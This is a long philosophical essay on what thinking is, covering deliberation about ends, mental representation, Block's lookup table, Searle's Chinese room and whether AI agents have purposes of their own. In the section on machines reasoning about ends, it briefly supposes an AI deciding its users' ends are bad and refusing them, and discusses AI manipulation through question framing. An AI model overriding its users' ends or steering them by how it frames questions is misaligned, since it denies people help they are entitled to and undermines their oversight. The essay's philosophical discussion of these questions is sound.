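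Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that the remark itself leaves room for deliberation about ends. Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about, "toward the end", covers two relations. One is the relation of a cause to its effect, as when a drug relieves pain. The other is the relation of a part to a whole. If a man wants a proper holiday, buying a train ticket is a means to it, but swimming in the sea every morning is part of the holiday. When he asks whether a proper holiday would include swimming or would be mostly sleep, he is deliberating about what his end consists of. Wiggins takes Aristotle to regard this as an intellectual problem, and to hold that we wish for the good because we think it good, whereas Hume would say that we think it good because we wish for it.

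Suppose a woman wants her widowed father to have a good life. He is 84 and has fallen twice this winter. He could stay in his own house with a carer visiting twice a day, or move to a residential home near her. She compares the costs, and learns that moving would cut his risk of a serious fall in the next year from 30 per cent to 10. So far she is looking for means to a goal she already has. But she can't yet tell which option is better, because the goal of "a good life" doesn't settle how much safety matters compared with everything he would leave behind.

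She thinks about how he spends his days. He mends clocks for half the street, and the people who bring them usually stay to talk. She realises that being useful to his neighbours is a large part of what a good life is for him, and that keeping him safe in a place where nobody needs him wouldn't be much of a success. This step isn't a search for means to a given goal. Mending clocks doesn't *cause* his good life the way a handrail prevents a fall, and the standard by which she now compares the two options wasn't in her goal when she began. With that standard, she can look for means again, and she has rails put in, moves his workbench downstairs and buys him an alarm to wear.

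She has to decide whether her father's contentment next year or his wishes today should count for more, and she can't settle that by predicting either more accurately. Someone might object that she has only discovered a fact about what he wants or what will make him happiest. That would be right if he had a firm wish and she had already decided to follow it. But he may be unsure himself, and after a few months he might be equally contented in either place.

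This kind of thinking is common because people often start with vague ends. *Ends and Means in Planning* says that a planner may have to make a vague end specific before using it to choose between options. It also describes a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. He achieved the end he was seeking by sacrificing something else he cared about but hadn't thought to mention. The daughter could make the same mistake by preventing falls so thoroughly that her father never got out of his chair.

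The philosopher Henry Richardson developed the idea into a theory. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he asks how people can specify an end non-arbitrarily when their other ends bear on the answer and may conflict with it. He extends the account to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake. He also uses worked examples to respond to the doubt that anyone but a philosopher ever deliberates about an ultimate end. The doubt is reasonable, since few people ask what their lives are ultimately for, but it doesn't affect cases like the daughter's.

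### Wanting to want something else

People can also disapprove of the goals they have. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants to be free of the craving, which is too strong for him. The other wants the drug too, but if he has conflicting desires, he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a *wanton*, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he put children and all non-human animals in the same class. He reserved the word "person" for those who want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. The lecture notes call this definition a bit stipulative, since an adult without any such preferences would surely still be a person.

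Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. An addict who works out which pharmacy has the weakest lock is thinking, whatever his attitude to his addiction. The wanton therefore counts against the claim that *all* thinkers evaluate their goals. The unwilling addict is a better example for the critics, because he can ask whether he wants to be moved by his desire for the drug. The wanton never considers that question, and thinking about it is different from planning a burglary.

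Some choices change the goals by which a person would judge them. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted tell you that you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one. Her main real example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. A woman who judges parenthood by her present preferences ignores those of the person she will become, but if she uses her future preferences, she relies on ones she doesn't have and may not want.

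Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has tried to bring these choices back within the theory of optimisation. On his account, people can estimate how parenthood would change them from evidence about how it changes others. They should then choose the option that scores highest on a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. For example, suppose a woman rates life without children at 7 and life as a parent at 4. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood at 10, and if she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. With equal weights on her present and future selves, having a child scores (4 + 10) / 2 = 7, the same as not having one. If her present self counts for slightly more, she should remain childless, and if it counts for slightly less, she should have the child.

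The calculation is useful, but its result depends on the weights, and her ratings of the two lives don't determine what those should be. Paul also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests need balancing, and that it assumes a rating of 7 means the same to the woman before and after she changes.

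The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that if our values explain our choices, it would be circular to use those same values to explain why we hold them. She and Sidney Morgenbesser compared some of life's largest decisions to taking one of several identical cans of soup from a shelf, which they called "picking" because nothing favours one can over another. This ought to worry Hume's critics as well, because if people merely pick their deepest goals, Simon was right about where reasoning stops. The critics need to describe how someone could acquire a goal without either calculating it from existing goals or picking it arbitrarily.

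In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that people usually come to value new things gradually, by working at it. Thomason, in a review also titled *Aspiration*, writes that people who decide to become parents "don't walk a cliff". They spend time with children and try to imagine having their own, and the decision comes in the middle of a longer change. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains Callard's theory with two students in a music class, Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but only if earning it helps her to value music for its own sake. She doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony. She can't say exactly what she hopes to get from the class, because only someone who already appreciated music could say that fully. Callard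 calls Jane's reason for listening *proleptic*, meaning that one side of it appeals to the person she is now and another reflects the person she is trying to become.

Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He ran for those reasons until it became easier, and eventually he loved running itself. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and only the balance between them changed. He also argues that people rarely understand their goals fully, so Jane's vagueness about music is not unusual. For example, a man arguing with a friend knows that the argument is about who was at fault, but he may not know that an old jealousy is behind it.

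This is a strong case against proleptic reasons, but a weaker one against the broader claim that thinking shapes goals. Katsafanas says he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running and ended up with an aim he hadn't had before. If people understand most of their goals as poorly as Jane understands hers, working out what a goal consists of must also be an ordinary part of thinking.

### Does a higher goal explain the change?

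Defenders of the optimisation view have a good reply to all of these cases, which is that whatever guides people when they revise their goals looks like a further goal. Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps, but he also lists reasons to change them. An agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trust it, or change its goals because it already wants to become compassionate. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one because they want to be the kind of person who loves a child. People may also give up some of their goals to reduce conflict with the rest. On this account, the daughter served a higher goal, perhaps doing right by her father, and Jane served the goal of becoming a music lover.

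Some readers of Aristotle support a similar idea. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, replies to Wiggins that there could be a single highest end without any universal rule for reaching it. Practical wisdom would still be needed, because how a person can achieve that end depends on their circumstances.

But a higher goal can change too. If each change serves a still higher goal, the chain of goals must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at a goal that no thinking can revise. Simon accepted that it stops, but it is hard to say where. Pleasure is definite enough to be the final goal, but people knowingly give it up for their children, for the truth or for revenge. "Living well" is more plausible, but like "a good life for my father", it can't be used to rank options until someone has worked out what it consists of. The higher goal was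 supposed to explain how people work that out.

An appeal to consistency avoids this regress, because people can compare their goals with one another without having a goal at the top. But there is usually more than one way to become consistent. The drinker whose preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa form a circle can break the circle by reversing any one of them, and the choice determines which drink becomes the favourite. The obvious way to choose is to taste the drinks again more attentively. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, defends something like this as a form of reasoning in its own right. He argues that people can learn what is worth wanting for its own sake by attending to pleasure, and that learning what they really desire can reveal conflicts they have to resolve.

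The critics also face a regress, since anyone who judges an end must judge it by some standard. They can reply that people judge each end by the others, and that any of them could later be revised. The daughter might test her idea of a good life against her father's pride and her own need to sleep at night, then decide that she has been giving sleep too much weight. A defender of the optimisation view can answer that this process also has a goal, namely whatever set of ends she would finally accept. But she has no representation of that set beforehand, so it is her goal only in the loose sense in which a brick has the goal of doing what it does. If "goal" is used that loosely, the theory is trivially true.

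Fehige (2001) gives a better version in *Instrumentalism*. He says the merit of the doctrine depends on how rich a notion of an "end" we start with. Roughly, he holds that something is dear to a person if fully imagining it would please her. People can then be wrong about their own ends and may have to think hard to discover them. This view is substantive, and it accounts for part of what the daughter does, because she may be discovering what she cared about all along. It works less well for Jane, who is trying to change what pleases her.

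The necessity claim can survive in a weak form, because while the daughter deliberates she has the goal of deciding what to do. The identity claim is harder to defend, because part of her thinking supplies the standard that an efficient search would need. This doesn't show that every thinker must choose its goals. Bostrom's sand-counter would have to invent instruments, test theories and notice its own mistakes, and it would be strange to deny that this is thinking just because it never asked whether the sand was worth counting.

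### Machines that reason about ends

Some philosophers want AI systems to ask such questions. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that optimise fixed objectives. Like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, people find it hard to state an objective without leaving out something important. Russell proposes that machines should pursue *our* objectives but remain uncertain what they are, which would give the machines a reason to ask us and to let us switch them off. Wright and Sparks go further than Russell and argue that machines should also consider which ends are good, because people sometimes want bad or pointless things. In their view, a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent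 machine", however efficient it is.

Bostrom would call such a machine intelligent, so the disagreement is partly about what "intelligent" means. Wright and Sparks's more substantial argument is that Russell adds uncertainty to his design without explaining exactly which kind a machine needs, whereas a machine that responded to reasons would have an explanation for its uncertainty. But the good behaviour of a machine that judges ends for itself would depend on how well it judges, and it might conclude that its users' ends are bad and refuse to help them, or do something worse.

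In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan also argues that success at reaching ends isn't enough for intelligence. In Guan's examples, a student solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner grows rich because neighbourhood prices happen to rise. Guan concludes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt them. The examples aren't enough to support that conclusion, because narrow skill or a single stroke of luck already adds little to a score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

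Even a machine that only follows instructions may need to work out what a goal means. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and expects AIs to meet many cases that people can't settle for them. His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric may or may not be, and an AI that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would constantly face harder cases. It often couldn't ask people, because the situation might be too complicated for them to understand or there might not be enough time. It might sometimes also foresee that people would answer yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so choosing the wording would steer their answer.

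That last case is a problem for the idea that an AI only has to predict what people would say. If their answer depends on how the AI asks, there isn't yet a single answer to predict, and the AI has to judge which way of asking is fair. Carlsmith also suspects that some of these questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. He therefore wants AIs to reason as humans would on reflection, and compares teaching them to do so with bringing someone up in a culture. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason this way, but thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to, since a superintelligence could know how people would extend the concept of manipulation and still not care. This is an application of Bostrom's thesis, and it means that an AI could use skill in philosophy merely to serve other goals. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic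 about ability, on the grounds that philosophy needs no slow experiments and that AIs can plausibly copy whatever allows humans to do it.

Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and help people to think than AIs that choose their own ends without limit. He points out that an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is wrong. Many mistakes about concepts, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, also do little harm. One reader of the essay objected that human philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong, and that developers would have to either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce them all. Carlsmith acknowledges that people might extend the same values in different ways, and he leaves open whose way an AI should follow.

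## The case that thinking is representing and understanding

Before the daughter could compare her father's safety with his usefulness to his neighbours, she had to be able to think *about* stairs, falls and clocks. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that she is a thinker because she has this ability. On their view, a process is thinking if it works with contents (what its states are about) that can be true or false, whether or not it serves a purpose. A passenger who sees a ruined castle from a train and concludes that it must be older than the railway is thinking, even if nothing he wants depends on its age.

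In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) traces the modern discussion to the Austrian philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon involves "direction toward an object". Unlike a magnet or a river, a belief about a river is directed at something.

### Models and sentences in the head

In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think by using a "small-scale model" of external reality. In his account, the brain translates outside events into internal symbols, derives further symbols from them by a process that runs parallel to the events, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. One of his comparisons was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. Its parts move in the same proportions as the components of the tide, so it can plot next month's high waters in advance, even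 though it looks nothing like the sea. Someone with such a model in their head can simulate a jump across a stream before attempting it.

The optimisation view also includes a world model, for testing plans. But if thinking is representing, running the model is already thinking, even if nobody acts on the result.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that mental representations are built like sentences. Suppose a woman believes that if the light is on, Sam is at home, and then sees that the light is on. According to Fodor, her brain concludes that Sam is at home by operating on the *form* of the inner sentences, and the same operation would work for any other pair with that form. This explains how a purely physical process can draw conclusions that fit the meanings of thoughts, since a machine can respond to the shapes of symbols. It also explains why people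 who can think one thought can think related ones. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can think that John loves Mary, as we would expect if both thoughts have the same parts. Martínez describes a similar test for having concepts, in which someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the bath is clean can also think that the soup is clean.

Other researchers believe that the brain mostly uses images, maps or patterns of activity that don't resemble sentences. The view that thinking is representing is compatible with any of these formats, provided the brain's states have contents.

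### How a state comes to be about something

The word "cat" is about cats because people use it to express thoughts about cats. Thoughts can't get their content in the same way, because that would require another reader inside the head, whose thoughts would need explaining too. Martínez shows that the simplest alternative, that a state is about whatever causes it, fails because it implies that nobody could ever be mistaken about anything. Suppose a hidden red bulb makes a white wall look red. The white wall now causes the same state as a red one. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "red, or white under a red bulb", which is true in both cases.

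Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, tried to solve the problem by appealing to functions. One thing *indicates* another if it makes the other more probable, as smoke makes fire more probable. It *represents* the other only if its function is to indicate it, meaning that evolution or learning put it to use because it carried that information. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. A heart can fail to pump, and an inner state can likewise fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

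Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark shape moves across its view, and the frog snaps at the shape. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past it, the cells fire and the frog swallows the pellet. If the cells' function is to indicate food, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. A critic can answer that the cells indicate small moving blobs, in which case there was no mistake. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, prefers to say that they indicate bugs, because the frog's response is suited to catching bugs. He stresses that a representation needs a user. Martínez makes the same point with the rings in a tree trunk, which tell a forester the tree's age but represent nothing to the tree, because no part of the tree uses them.

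In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea also starts from what a system does. It must produce some outcome in varied circumstances, and a process such as evolution or learning must have stabilised that outcome. Its inner states then have content if they correlate with or map features of the surroundings in ways that help explain how the system achieves the outcome. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and the rat uses them to find its way to food. If they fire as though the rat were at the north door when it is at the south door, it will set off in the wrong direction.

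The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's account leaves contents with nothing to explain. We could say that the rat went wrong because it misrepresented its position, but we could also explain the mistake without mentioning meaning, by saying that the cells normally fire at the north door and that this firing normally leads to a left turn. Shea has replied, and the dispute is still open. At the least, talking about contents makes it much easier to see what the rat's mistakes have in common.

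Both accounts make representation depend on something close to goals. A frog's internal state is about bugs because it helped frogs catch them. This supports the optimisation view, because it suggests that a creature with no history of achieving anything couldn't represent anything either. But it doesn't establish the necessity claim, since the function belongs to the ability, not to every use of it. Human hands presumably evolved for gripping and climbing, yet people also use them to wave. The passenger may be able to think about castles only because his ancestors had to keep track of predators and shelter, but his thought about this castle needn't serve any goal.

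### A machine that looks up its answers

If thinking requires contents, a system could achieve its goals without thinking. The philosopher Ned Block gave the most famous example, a version of the giant table of responses, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, so his argument applies directly to thinking.

A judge types messages to Block's machine for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a huge team could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps writing that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would have said them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three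 sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The argument's two premises are that such a machine is logically possible and that it wouldn't think. If both are true, the ability to give sensible answers isn't enough for thinking, and it matters how a system produces them. Block supports the second premise by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but he contributes nothing to them. Block doesn't require thinkers to work like humans, and would call Martians intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked very differently from ours.

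*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument could succeed if the machine's conversation differed from a person's, perhaps because it couldn't comment on what was happening in the room. But Block can extend the table to a robot by listing sequences of camera images as well as typed sentences.

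The main reply is that the table is too large to exist. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations. A branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say would be smaller, but by the judge's sixth message it would already have 10^90 branches, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper whose title states its conclusion, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If so, a long, sensible conversation is good evidence of thought, because no machine could have produced it from memory.

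Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. This reply is reasonable if the question is what thinking *is*, so his example counts against any identity claim that considers only results. It is weaker against the sufficiency claim, which applies only to efficient systems.

Block also anticipates a defence based on efficiency. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that anyone who adds efficiency as a condition has accepted his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He is right, but the concession is very small, since a limit on memory and time doesn't require the system to represent or understand anything. He then describes a machine that might satisfy the condition by predicting everything you say from the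 path of every particle in your body. It would solve the same equations over and over, so the work wouldn't explode. Block thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, but that is much less obvious than it was for the table, because the calculation would follow each step of your reasoning as it happened in your brain.

### The Chinese room

Searle's argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) was meant to apply to every computer program, however efficient. He began with programs that answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail.

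Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to send out in response to which other shapes. Unknown to him, the shapes coming in are a story and questions about it, and the shapes he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, and he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the program works only with the forms of the symbols and nothing in it determines what they mean.

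The main reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer isn't conclusive, because a person may be unaware of what a part of them does. But Searle points to a real difference. When he reads a story about a hamburger in English, he knows it is about a hamburger, but in Chinese he can tell only that one squiggle follows another. If someone passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he might write back a sensible reply about the nearest exit but not leave, because he wouldn't know what the note said.

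A natural remedy is to connect the symbols to the world by putting the program in a robot with a camera and legs. Searle replies that he could sit inside the robot too, receiving symbols from the camera and sending others to the legs without knowing he was doing so. But if Dretske or Shea is right, the robot's symbols could be about fire even if Searle doesn't know it, because they reliably indicate fire and steer the robot away from it. Similarly, the frog's cells are about bugs although no cell knows anything about bugs.

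Searle's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about programs considered in isolation. A program that adds 3 and 2 might be counting eggs or prisoners, and its rules don't determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion, that programming a computer doesn't by itself produce understanding, from a broader one, that the human mind isn't an information-processing system like a computer. The broader conclusion needs more support than the thought experiment provides.

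Searle doesn't deny that machines can think, since he regards people as biological machines that do. He believes that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and points out that nobody expects to get milk from a computer simulation of lactation. But a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill really does add up the bill, and Searle hasn't shown that thinking is more like making milk than like doing sums. (Some philosophers think that consciousness gives thoughts their content, which would explain what the room lacks.)

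### Reaching an outcome without representing it

Other critics argue that intelligent behaviour needs far fewer representations than Craik and Fodor supposed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's favourite example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. An engine speeds up when its load gets lighter or its steam pressure rises, but factories needed a steady speed.

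Bechtel explains how the governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the valve partly closes as they rise. Less steam then reaches the engine, which slows down. If the engine slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

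At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle obeys a simple equation:

cos θ = g / (lω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of rotation. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they hang at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute and at about 53 degrees when it makes 70.

An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measured the speed, compared it with the desired speed, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. Van Gelder says that the governor's arms and the engine instead influence each other continuously, without these separate steps or any symbols. He considers this relationship too subtle for the idea of representation to capture. He also notes that the arms lag behind whenever the engine's speed is changing, so their angle doesn't even correlate properly with the speed.

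Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the engine. Watt added the arms because the valve couldn't respond to the speed directly but could respond to an angle. The lag only means that the arms are sometimes slightly wrong, as any representation can be. This is a good reply, but if a pair of metal arms can represent, then representing isn't enough to make something a thinker, and those who define thinking as representing need a stricter condition. Bechtel mentions a possible one from Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, that some tasks require higher-level representations because they concern things that aren't present. The governor is always connected to its engine, while the nurse lying awake has to think about a classroom she has never taught in.

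The governor is weak evidence against the optimisation view, because it is no more general than a thermostat. It shows only that a simple device can be directed at an outcome.

Van Gelder was arguing against the theory that the mind is a digital computer, and he suggested that much of human cognition may work more like the governor. Catching a ball is a plausible example. A fielder could calculate where the ball will land and run there, but Martínez describes another method, which is to run so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed. A fielder who keeps doing this will reach the ball without predicting where it will land.

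The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on similar principles at MIT in the 1980s. One layer of a robot's control system steered it away from obstacles, another made it wander, and further layers added other behaviors. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly. His group's robot Herbert roamed the offices collecting empty drink cans. It had no map of the building and no overall plan, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Brooks thought robots did better to keep checking the world than to maintain a detailed model of it.

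Brooks rejected explicit representations of *goals*, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its main title with his best-known paper, quotes him saying this to correct critics, who often thought he rejected representation altogether. Herbert was therefore outcome-directed without being goal-directed. Such robots can do well in a cluttered office, but a robot that never represents anything out of range of its sensors couldn't decide on Monday what to bring on Friday. Fielders running for a ball probably manage without much representation, but it is harder to believe this of someone planning a holiday or wondering about a castle.

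### What understanding adds

Understanding something takes more than representing it correctly. Suppose a baker tells a boy that the boy's bread didn't rise because the yeast was dead. The boy now knows why it didn't rise, but he may not know whether more flour would have helped, or why very hot water would have caused the same problem. The philosopher Stephen Grimm and others argue that understanding requires being able to answer such questions.

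Successful prediction isn't enough for understanding either. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of 223 lunar months, without knowing that the earth's shadow causes them. Their records were a little like Block's table, though far smaller, because they answered one kind of question well and didn't help with any other. Someone who understands eclipses can also say what would happen if the moon were farther away.

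Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, reviews several accounts of what understanding consists of. Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see at once that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. Catherine Elgin allows that understanding can include "felicitous falsehoods". Gas particles take up space, but physicists understand real gases better by pretending that the particles don't. If she is right, some of the most useful parts of understanding are false, so it must be more than a collection of true representations.

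Walters argues that understanding evolved to serve prediction and that the two support each other, whereas a common view is that science has to trade one against the other. Ecologists, for example, use statistical models that predict well but are extremely hard to understand, and a simplified model that people can understand may predict less accurately. Saying that people understand things in order to explain them leads in a circle, because others say that people explain things in order to understand them. If the skills involved in understanding served only to produce more understanding, someone who already understood everything would have no use for them, but that person would still find predictions useful.

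One objection is that a creature that cared only about prediction would sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Walters replies that people expect the world to change, so they wouldn't trust the darkness to last. They explore because a surprise now can prevent a worse one later. She concludes that understanding is a way of managing a body of information, including judging how far to trust each part in a given situation. An ecologist may not understand a statistical model today, but with enough time and effort she could learn why it works and when it is likely to fail. Walters admits that this long view makes the theory harder to test, because almost any apparently pointless activity might eventually improve someone's predictions.

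If Walters is right, understanding serves prediction, and prediction helps people steer towards their goals. The optimisation view can then treat understanding as a tool of successful agents. But people can use an ability for purposes other than the one it evolved for. Walters notes that it would be strange to say humans evolved deductive reasoning in order to develop formal logic. A logician who spends a year on a proof is using that ability, and may not be trying to predict anything. Knowing that understanding serves prediction also doesn't tell us whether a given system understands, since the Babylonians predicted eclipses without understanding what caused them.

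### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that understanding is an extra ingredient that some capable systems have and others lack. He used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities whose owners don't know what they are doing or why it works. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the whole structure. Dennett credited Charles Darwin with showing that natural selection can design organisms without understanding them, and Alan Turing with showing that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

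In his view, comprehension is built from such competences and comes in degrees. The architect Antoni Gaudí drew plans for his church in Barcelona, and could explain them and revise them when something went wrong. Yet his neurons had no more understanding of churches than termites have of mounds. He differed from termites because his brain had organised its many small abilities into larger ones, including the ability to examine and explain his own work.

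This answers Searle directly. If no neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, the man in the room needn't understand it either. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, makes a related point using the "Cartesian theater", Dennett's name for the picture of the mind as a cinema with a little observer inside. Masley thinks people who deny that machines can think often rely on this picture without noticing, and he argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Searle's supporters can reply that a brain doesn't need an observer inside it to differ from a rulebook. But they then have to say what the difference is, and Searle's term "causal powers" names it without explaining it.

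Dennett's account brings the two views of thinking closer together, because it defines understanding by what a system can do. It still distinguishes a thinker from Block's table by how their abilities are built up. If someone erased every conversation about broken lifts from the table, the machine would have no reply when the judge mentioned one. A person who had never heard of a broken lift, but knew something about motors, cables and doors, could work out what might have gone wrong.

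## The case that a thinker must have purposes of its own

Someone stuck in a broken lift has a reason to work out what is wrong with it: she wants to get out. A language model might find the fault better than she can, but it loses nothing if the lift never moves again. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference matters to whether the model is thinking at all. They agree with the optimisation view that goals are central to thought, but deny that pursuing a goal set by someone else is enough, however efficiently a system does it.

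### Cochrane's argument

The philosopher Tom Cochrane gives a short version of the argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He asks whether AI agents have mental states at all, a step he thinks people usually skip when they ask whether the agents are conscious. Theories of consciousness mostly assume that a creature has mental states and try to explain what makes some of them conscious and others not.

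His first premise is Brentano's claim that mental states are about something. His second is that being about something is a task, because whenever people see or think, they are trying to pick out some part of the world. Even glancing around a room is a task, since the eyes receive only patterns of light, which the person has to use to get her bearings. A task is something done to achieve a goal, so he concludes that anything with mental states must have goals.

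Cochrane adds that a thinker's goals must be its own. People use thermostats to control the temperature and books to refer to things, but the thermostats and books don't have those goals themselves. An AI agent would be different only if its goals didn't depend on a human's, and he thinks they always do. Such agents invent complicated and unexpected sub-goals, but these make sense only as part of what people have asked for. Similarly, a footballer's run past a defender makes sense only as a way to score, and scoring makes sense only as part of playing football.

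If Cochrane is right, thinking requires pursuing goals, because every mental state serves a goal. Pursuing goals would still not be enough for thinking, because a system could pursue other people's goals very well without having any thoughts.

The easiest premise to doubt is that every mental state is a task. According to Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), philosophers of action contrast reasoning one's way to a solution with having it turn up while one's mind is wandering. A solution that turns up this way is still about the problem, although the person wasn't trying to do anything. Cochrane could answer that the person's brain was working on the problem without the person noticing. But then the task belongs to a part of the person, and parts of an AI system perform tasks too.

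The football example shows that a sub-goal gets its point from a larger goal, but the larger goal could belong to someone else. If a coach tells a player to make a run that draws a defender out of position, the run makes sense because of the coach's plan, even if the player doesn't know the plan.

### Purposes imposed from outside

Nicholas Shea is more generous to AI agents than Cochrane is. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), a summary of his paper in *Mind & Language*, he holds that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, whereas rocks and glaciers have none. But he thinks AI agents currently act for purposes people have imposed on them, while organisms act for purposes of their own. He says that purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, and that they don't arise this way in today's AI systems, even when those systems start to pursue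 goals nobody intended.

Shea's earlier paper, *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024), helps to explain how a purpose can arise without a designer. It describes outcomes that a system produces now because it produced them in the past. Shea recognises three processes that can bring this about: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the system's own persistence. All three apply to a bird that hides seeds in autumn and digs them up in winter. Its ancestors left more descendants because they found their seeds. The bird itself has improved by finding some seeds and missing others, and it is alive partly because of the seeds it has already eaten. Looking for seeds therefore has a purpose, even though nobody intended the bird to do it.

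AI training complicates this account because it also involves learning from feedback. A coding agent runs a program's tests partly because doing so led to reward during training, so a history of feedback can't be enough to make a purpose the agent's own. One way to draw Shea's distinction is by what the feedback depends on. The bird keeps looking for seeds because they benefit it, whereas the coding agent runs tests because its developers chose to reward working programs. The agent would have been no worse off if they had rewarded broken ones.

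This would also explain why an unintended goal doesn't qualify. If the maze system trained on red doors chases other red objects, it does so only because approaching red things happened to score well by a standard its designers chose. Reaching a red object does nothing for the system. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) discusses the objection that developers "grow" AI systems through training, so the systems' goals emerge from within. It answers that somebody outside the system defined the error that training reduces, whereas an embryo builds its own body, including the boundary between itself and everything else.

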